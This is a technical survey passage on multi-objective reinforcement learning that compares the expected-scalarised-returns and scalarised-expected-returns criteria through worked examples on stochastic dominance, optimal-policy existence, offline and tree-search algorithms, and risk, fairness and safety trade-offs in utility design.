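The study used one tiny environment and one utility function, with variants designed to expose weaknesses. It therefore shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they would fail elsewhere. It suggests that earlier research overlooked the problem partly because most benchmarks contained little randomness. For future work, it recommends policy gradient methods because they adjust the whole policy at once.

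### When the utility function is unknown

When u is unknown during training, an algorithm for SER can compare policies by their value vectors, but under ESR this can discard a policy that some user would want. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give an example with two lotteries. One gives (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal probability. The other gives (0, 2) with probability 0.9 and (5, 2) with probability 0.1. Their averages are (0, 2) and (0.5, 2), so the second Pareto-dominates the first. Yet a user who needs at least 10 on the first objective can get it only from the first lottery, with probability 0.5.

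An algorithm for ESR must therefore keep the distribution of returns. Hayes and colleagues compare distributions by first-order stochastic dominance. For single numbers, X dominates Y if, for every threshold z, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed z. Equivalently, F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z, where F(z) is the probability of a result no higher than z. For return vectors, z contains one threshold per objective, and F(z) is the probability that no objective exceeds its threshold. ESR dominance also requires F_X(z) < F_Y(z) for at least one z. The ESR set consists of the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates.

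Röpke and colleagues (2023) used the same comparison to define the distributional undominated set, which contains every policy whose return distribution is not stochastically dominated by another policy's. The set includes the Pareto front, because a dominated policy cannot have a higher average return on any objective than the policy that dominates it.

Rodriguez-Soto states that every user with a strictly increasing utility function prefers a stochastically dominant policy. This is true with one objective but not always with several. Suppose X yields (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability, and Y yields (1, 1) or (3, 3) with equal probability. X dominates Y by the definition above, because only Y can leave both objectives at 1. But if utility is the product of the objectives, the expected utility is 3 for X and 5 for Y. With two objectives, the guarantee holds for users who value a gain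 on one objective no more when the other is high than when it is low. For other users, pruning by this criterion can remove the best policy.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a planning algorithm. The algorithm computes a set of return distributions for each state, working backwards from those of the next states, and removes the dominated ones. On Space Traders, the resulting ESR set contained one policy that is not on the Pareto front. The probabilities in the table imply that this policy teleports out and returns directly. Travelling out directly and teleporting back has the same success rate, 76.5%, and is faster on average (5.5 time units against 6.7). But suppose a user values success within 8 time units at 1, a failure that takes no time at 0.2, and anything else at 0. The extra policy then has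 an expected utility of 0.795, higher than that of any other deterministic policy.

### Does an optimal policy exist?

Rodriguez-Soto proves that, under SER, a continuous u guarantees an optimal policy from any given state of a finite MOMDP. The achievable value vectors form a closed and bounded region, and a continuous function has a maximum on such a region. Without continuity there may be no optimum. Suppose one action yields (1, 0) and another (0, 1), and the utility of an expected return (x, y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. Choosing the first action with probability p > 0 gives a utility of 2 − p/2. A smaller p is always better, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears and utility falls to 1.

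For ESR, the corresponding theorem depends on the unproved assumption that a stationary policy can produce any return that some policy can produce. Its conclusion, that some stationary policy is at least as good as every policy with memory, does not follow even if the assumption is true. Suppose the first step yields (2, 0) or (0, 2) at random and always leads to the same state, where the agent chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Utility is again the product. An agent with memory can always finish with (2, 2), which is worth 4. A stationary policy finishes with (2, 2) only half the time, so it averages 2. The assumption still holds in this example, because a stationary policy that chooses at random can produce every possible return.

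It is easier to prove that an optimal policy exists if the agent has memory. If runs have a fixed length and there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, then there are finitely many augmented states, and an optimal policy exists for every utility function u, even if u is discontinuous.

Rodriguez-Soto also shows by counterexample that, under ESR, there may be no policy that is optimal from every state. The first step always yields (1, 0), the agent then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4), and utility is x² + y². From the first state, the total rewards are (1, 6) and (5, 4), with utilities of 37 and 41, so (4, 4) is the better choice. If the agent starts in the second state instead, the utilities are 36 and 32, so (0, 6) is better.

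| Choice at the second step | Utility from the start | Utility from the second step, counted afresh |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 1² + 6² = 37 | 0² + 6² = 36 |
| (4, 4) | 5² + 4² = 41 | 4² + 4² = 32 |

From the start, (4, 4) is better than (0, 6). One step later, (0, 6) appears better if the calculation ignores the (1, 0) already collected, and then no policy is optimal from both states. Once the agent counts the (1, 0), (4, 4) is better at the second step too, by 41 to 37. As incremental rewards, (4, 4) adds 40 and (0, 6) adds 36. Ignoring the (1, 0) would be right for a run that began in that state with nothing accrued, but that is a different augmented state and can have a different best action.

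Under SER, the best plan from the starting state can conflict with one recalculated later, even when the agent counts the reward it has already accrued. In Space Traders, the best deterministic plan from A takes the indirect route back, but recalculating at B favours the direct route. The plans differ because the calculation at A includes ships lost in other runs, so the agent has to stick to its original plan. Rodriguez-Soto warns that users can miss such conflicts when algorithms optimise only from the starting state.

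### Optimising both kinds of non-linearity

Kim and colleagues' aggregation–expectation–transformation (AET) framework combines the two criteria in one objective, G(E[F(R)]), where R is the return vector and G is now a function. F converts the return of each run into one or more utilities, and G combines their averages into a single score. If F leaves the returns unchanged, the objective is SER with G as the utility function. If G is linear, the objective is ESR. The framework can express, for instance, a preference for each run to specialise in one objective while the objectives are balanced across runs.

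AETDICE handles F with the augmented state and an incremental reward for each utility. Each average utility is then a sum of its rewards, weighted by how often the policy visits each augmented state and takes each action there. If G is concave, finding the best frequencies is a convex optimisation problem, so every local optimum is a global one. Optimising these frequencies takes the whole policy into account, which Q-learning does not do.

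AETDICE learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs. It estimates the ratio of how often the best policy would take each recorded action to how often that action appears in the data, with a penalty for differing too much from the data. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by its ratio.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot's two objectives were its speeds in two perpendicular directions. F was exponential, which favours specialisation within a run, and G was a sum of logarithms, which favours balance across runs. With the better of two datasets, AETDICE scored 13.69 and the next best method 13.05. Because G is logarithmic, this means AETDICE's product of the two average utilities was about 1.9 times as high. The robot committed to one direction in 67% of runs and to the other in 33%. The advantage was less consistent for a two-legged robot. AETDICE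 led by 14.37 to 14.01 on one dataset, but on the other its lead of 13.87 to 13.78 was well within the variation between trials.

Another experiment with the two-legged robot showed why several utilities can help. When utility depended only on distance relative to energy use, and strongly favoured saving energy, the robot often collapsed. Adding a second utility for staying upright prevented this.

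AETDICE's added complexity may be unnecessary for optimising ESR alone. Kim and colleagues also ran a standard offline algorithm on the augmented state with the incremental rewards. It scored higher on ESR than AETDICE in a maze with three goals (7.20 against 6.79) and slightly lower with two goals (6.56 against 6.67).

AETDICE also needs more varied data than an ordinary offline algorithm, because the recorded runs must cover combinations of state and accrued reward, which becomes harder with each added objective. G must be concave, so AETDICE cannot handle hard thresholds on averages, such as the 88% in Space Traders. Its optimal policies may be random, so it also does not solve the problem of finding the best deterministic policy under SER, at which Q-learning failed in Space Traders.

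## Risk and safety under each criterion

### Rare disasters

SER can hide rare disasters because it averages the harm from many runs before applying the utility function u. Suppose the objectives are a benefit and a harm, and u equals the benefit, minus 100 if the harm exceeds 10. Policy A always gives a benefit of 10 and a harm of 8. Policy B always gives a benefit of 14, but its harm is 0 in 80% of runs and 30 in the other 20%. Policy B's average harm is only 6, so under SER it scores 14 and beats policy A, which scores 10. ESR applies u to each run before averaging, so policy B scores −6 and policy A still scores 10.

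| Policy | Average benefit | Average harm | Runs with harm above 10 | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 6 | 20% | 14 | −6 |

Under SER, B incurs no penalty because its average harm is below the limit. Under ESR, a fifth of its runs incur the penalty, so its score is 14 − 20 = −6. B also Pareto-dominates A, so a user choosing from the Pareto front would never see A.

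If B leads to disaster with probability p, its ESR is 14 − 100p, which falls below A's once p exceeds 4%. B has the higher SER until p exceeds one third, when its average harm passes 10.

The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose policy C gives a benefit of 14 and causes a harm of 2,000 in 1% of runs and none in the rest. Its average harm is 20, so its SER is −86. But its ESR is 13, which is better than A's, because u deducts 100 whether the harm is 11 or 2,000. For the same reason, an agent optimising ESR has no incentive to prevent further harm in a run that has already exceeded the limit.

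### ESR is not always cautious

Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call ESR "naturally risk-aware", meaning that it takes the spread of outcomes into account. It avoids risk when u is concave, seeks risk when u is convex, and is neutral when u is linear. The table compares a guaranteed 5 with an even chance of 0 or 9.

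| Utility | Criterion | Sure 5 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | SER | 25 | 20.25 |
| x² | ESR | 25 | 40.5 |
| √x | SER | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| √x | ESR | 2.24 | 1.5 |

With a single objective and an increasing u, SER always ranks the option with the higher average return higher, which here is the certain return of 5. With u = x², ESR is less cautious than SER.

The attitude to risk can also change during a run. Hayes and colleagues give the example of bankers before the 2008 crash, whose salaries were safe but whose bonuses depended on their returns. Suppose the bonus equals the year's total profit, or 0 if there is a loss. A banker who has lost 10 so far would still get no bonus after a safe gain of 5, but an even gamble on gaining or losing 20 gives an expected bonus of 5, so the banker gambles. A banker who has made 20 so far would get a bonus of 25 with the safe gain and 20 on average with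 the gamble, so this banker takes the safe gain.

ESR therefore requires more information about the user than SER does. The utilities xy and ln(xy) rank all sure outcomes in the same order, so they always lead to the same choice under SER, but they can lead to different choices under ESR. For example, if the choice is between a sure (4, 4) and an even gamble on (1, 1) or (8, 8), the gamble is better with xy (32.5 against 16), but the sure outcome is better with ln(xy), by 2.77 to 2.08. A program that learns u by asking users to compare sure outcomes cannot tell these two utilities apart, so for ESR it must also ask about gambles. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) similarly notes that trade-offs between objectives cannot always be separated from risk.

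A designer can instead set the attitude to risk explicitly. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the entropic risk measure, which scores a random result X as −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)]. For the gamble on 0 or 9, this gives 3.5 if β = 0.1 and 0.7 if β = 1, and it approaches the average of 4.5 as β approaches 0. If X is the utility of a run, this measure ranks policies the same way as ESR with the utility −e^(−βu). Raising β therefore increases caution without changing how u ranks guaranteed results. The paper presents a planning method that provably finds a solution to any desired accuracy, and tests it on several kinds of task, including multi-objective ones.

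Another measure, conditional value at risk, averages only a specified worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 20% of runs, policy B has an average harm of 30 and policy A has 8.

### Planning for the utility of each run

Hayes and colleagues optimise ESR with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures before each decision. Their program adds the rewards from each simulation to those already received, applies u to the total, and credits that utility to the actions that produced it. It then takes the action with the highest average utility.

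Two versions of the tree search, NLU-MCTS and DMCTS, differ in how they choose which actions to simulate. NLU-MCTS gives a bonus to actions that it has rarely tried. DMCTS keeps many estimates of each action's expected utility and updates a random subset of them, half on average, after each simulation. To choose the next action to simulate, it draws one estimate per action at random and picks the action with the highest draw. The spread of these estimates reflects uncertainty about the expected utility, so the attitude to risk still comes only from the utility function u.

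In the first tests, on a single-objective problem, DMCTS achieved higher utility than NLU-MCTS with both a convex utility function, max(0, x)², and a concave one, √(x + 150).

In Fishwood, a multi-objective test, each run has 13 steps. At each step the agent goes either to the river, where it catches a fish with probability 0.25, or to the woods, where it finds a piece of wood with probability 0.65. Cooking a fish takes two pieces of wood, and utility is the number of fish the agent can cook. An agent with two pieces of wood, no fish and five steps left should go fishing, which gives it a 76% chance of being able to cook at least one fish.

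DMCTS did best, followed by NLU-MCTS, and both beat the policy gradient method EUPG. C51 learns the distribution of future returns, but it failed to learn a consistent policy because it applied u to the reward from each step, and no single step yields both fish and wood. Learning a distribution is therefore not enough if the algorithm applies u before summing the rewards.

In a larger test, the agent controlled one of ten generators supplying a city for 24 hours. During a storm in the last nine hours, wind power had a 15% chance each hour of being 25% below its planned level and the same chance of being 25% above it. The utility was the negative of the product of the cost, the emissions and a penalty for exceeding operating limits. DMCTS averaged −1.54 × 10²¹, EUPG −1.75 × 10²¹ and NLU-MCTS −1.80 × 10²¹. This utility is questionable from a safety point of view because, for a given total,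 multiplying losses favours uneven ones. For example, losses of 1 and 9 have a product of 9, while losses of 5 and 5 have a product of 25.

These experiments show that planning for ESR is feasible when u is known and the agent can simulate its environment. They do not compare ESR with SER, so they do not show how much safety ESR adds.

### Who bears the risk?

Mertens and colleagues compared the criteria directly in a simulated workplace. Every day for 30 days, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. The workers' skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, so the most toxic task gives them average doses of 17.5, 28 and 56.

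Each worker's dose is a separate objective. The utility function adds up one S-shaped term per worker, which falls from 1 to 0 as the dose rises, most steeply around 25 for a daily dose and 400 for a monthly dose. Mertens and colleagues trained one policy each for ESR, SER and RSR, and a fourth for the product of all three utilities. RSR here applies the utility function to each day's doses.

| Trained for | Schedule learned |
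|---|---|
| ESR | Rotated the workers, with monthly doses around 400 for all three but some daily doses above 25 |
| SER | Rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep them below 400, and sacrificed worker 3 |
| RSR | Tended to keep workers on the tasks that matched their skill |
| All three | Gave worker 3 the most toxic task even more often than the SER policy did |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that SER is unsuitable where risk matters. Their experiment, which they present as an illustration, is weak evidence for this because they ran each method with only three random seeds and used a different algorithm for each criterion. SER is also hard to optimise from sampled runs, because unbiased estimates of its gradient are typically unavailable when u is non-linear (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*).

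A bigger problem is that the utility function itself favours sacrifice. The next table shows the monthly utility of three schedules with the noise left out, so SER and ESR give the same scores.

| Schedule | Monthly doses of workers 1, 2 and 3 | Utility (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled workers do more toxic tasks | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 |
| All workers receive equal doses | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 |
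| Worker 3 always does the most toxic task, worker 1 the next | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 |

Equal doses score worst because they leave everyone slightly above 400. No schedule can give all three workers a lower dose. The tasks have a total toxicity of 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. A worker's dose is the toxicity they handle multiplied by one minus their skill, so equal doses of t require t/0.25 + t/0.4 + t/0.8 = 3,150, which gives t ≈ 406. Mertens and colleagues take the sacrifice of worker 3 as a sign that the employer needs more workers or better protection.

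Sacrificing worker 3 scores best because, once a dose is far above 400, raising it further barely lowers utility. The noise is too small to make equal doses better, so sacrificing worker 3 also scores best under ESR. The schedule learned for ESR was more even because its algorithm had not found the best policy. The fourth policy was probably not optimal either. The first schedule in the table scores 10.9 on the product of the three utilities, and the third scores 7.9.

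A different utility function would protect worker 3. In their practical guide, Hayes and colleagues suggest that where fairness matters, the utility function should maximise the result of the worst-off person. The lowest individual utility is 0.47 with equal doses, 0.08 in the first schedule and almost 0 in the third, so equal doses would be best under this function.

### What SER can express

Subramani and colleagues showed that SER can express every ordering of policies that ESR can, because a designer may change the objectives as well as u. In the first example, one could add a third objective with a reward of −1 whenever a run's harm exceeds 10, so that its expected value is minus the probability of a disaster. If the utility is the benefit plus 100 times this third objective, SER scores A at 10 and B at −6, the same scores as under ESR.

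For stationary policies, any ESR score is a function of the value vector if there is one objective for each possible transition between states, although the function may be very complicated. The value vector then contains the expected discounted number of times each transition happens. These numbers determine how the policy acts in every state it reaches, and therefore its distribution of returns.

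The result does not make SER safer for a given u and set of objectives. With the original two objectives, B still ranks higher under SER. SER can also express orderings that ESR cannot, and some of these are unreasonable. Suppose the objectives are a run's profit and its square. A utility function of their averages can then equal the average profit minus the variance of profit. A sure profit of 0 scores 0, while an even gamble on 0 or 4 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. A user with this utility function would therefore choose the sure profit, even though the gamble cannot turn out worse.

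Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a scalar reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks. ESR methods avoid this limit by adding the accrued reward to the state.

### Absolute priority for safety

A designer may want safety to have absolute priority over performance. No real-valued utility function can represent this lexicographic order when safety varies continuously. Such a function would have to give (s, 1) a higher utility than (s, 0) for every safety level s, where the second number is performance. The intervals between these two utilities could not overlap for different safety levels, because a safer outcome must always have higher utility. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more safety levels than rational numbers.

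A utility function can still select the same best policy as an order that puts safety first. In an example by Rodriguez-Soto, the agent chooses between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first number is safety. The utility 10x + y correctly selects (1, 1). It does not represent the whole order, because it gives an average result of (0.5, 1) a score of 6 and the slightly safer (0.51, 0.49) only 5.59.

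In a finite problem, maximising a linear utility function with enough weight on safety always gives the lexicographically best expected return. The weight required depends on the problem. For example, if the safer of two policies is better by 0.001 in safety but worse by 10 in performance, safety must have more than 10,000 times the weight of performance.

Rodriguez-Soto states a more general theorem for finite problems. If a preference is complete and transitive and has a best policy in every state, then some utility function has the same best policies. The proof gives positive utility to the best policies and 0 to all others. Constructing this utility therefore requires knowing the best policies in advance, and an agent learning from it would receive 0 for a nearly best policy, the same as for the worst.

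The theorem also fails for ESR. A user may prefer an even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) to every other policy, as in the SER example with a logarithmic utility. ESR cannot represent this preference because it never requires randomness, so at least one of the two actions would score at least as well as the mix.

When safety has absolute priority, the ranking of policies depends on how safety is measured. In the first example, B ranks above A despite its disasters if safety means low average harm, but A ranks first if it means a low probability of exceeding the limit. Absolute priority also lets a tiny difference in safety override any difference in performance. The practical guide describes methods that relax this priority by allowing some slack, which is a limited loss on the first objective in return for gains on the others.

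### Wrong utilities and missing objectives

Both criteria score a policy only by its return vectors, so neither accounts for a harm that no objective measures. If the rewards for a reservoir cover flooding and irrigation but not fish, two policies with the same flooding and irrigation results get the same score, even if one kills all the fish. Users can add the missing objective when they review the policy, but only if they notice the problem.

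Excluding random policies, as the practical guide does for the reservoir, is not a sufficient safeguard either, because a deterministic policy can lead to disaster if the environment is random. Policy B, for example, could take the same actions in every run and still cause a harm of 30 whenever it rained heavily.

A designer who is unsure which reward function is right can train for several at once, as GX-Chen and colleagues do for language models. Their method draws several actions, scores each under a range of possible reward functions, and counts only the highest score under each function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each gives 1 to a different action and 0 to the other. With two draws, always choosing the same action scores 0.5 on average, while choosing at random scores 0.75. The method suits a program that can offer several answers, but it does not help a dam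 operator who can release water only once, because with a single draw every policy scores 0.5.

Hayes and colleagues argue in their guide that multi-objective methods are a suitable basis for human-aligned agents, whose behaviour matches people's objectives and avoids harm. Separate objectives make safety, fairness and legal limits explicit alongside the agent's main task. Risk can be an objective too, measured by the variance of the reward, the worst outcome or the probability of entering a known error state. The guide also cites Elfwing and Seymour, who argued from biological evidence that agents may behave more safely if they learn separate values for rewards and punishments.

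This argument is strongest for harms that the designer can identify in advance. An objective that records each disaster would show B's 20% disaster rate under both criteria. The agent would still trade disasters against benefits at whatever rate u sets. With a penalty of 100 per disaster, raising B's benefit from 14 to 31 would make B better than A, even though a fifth of its runs would still end in disaster.
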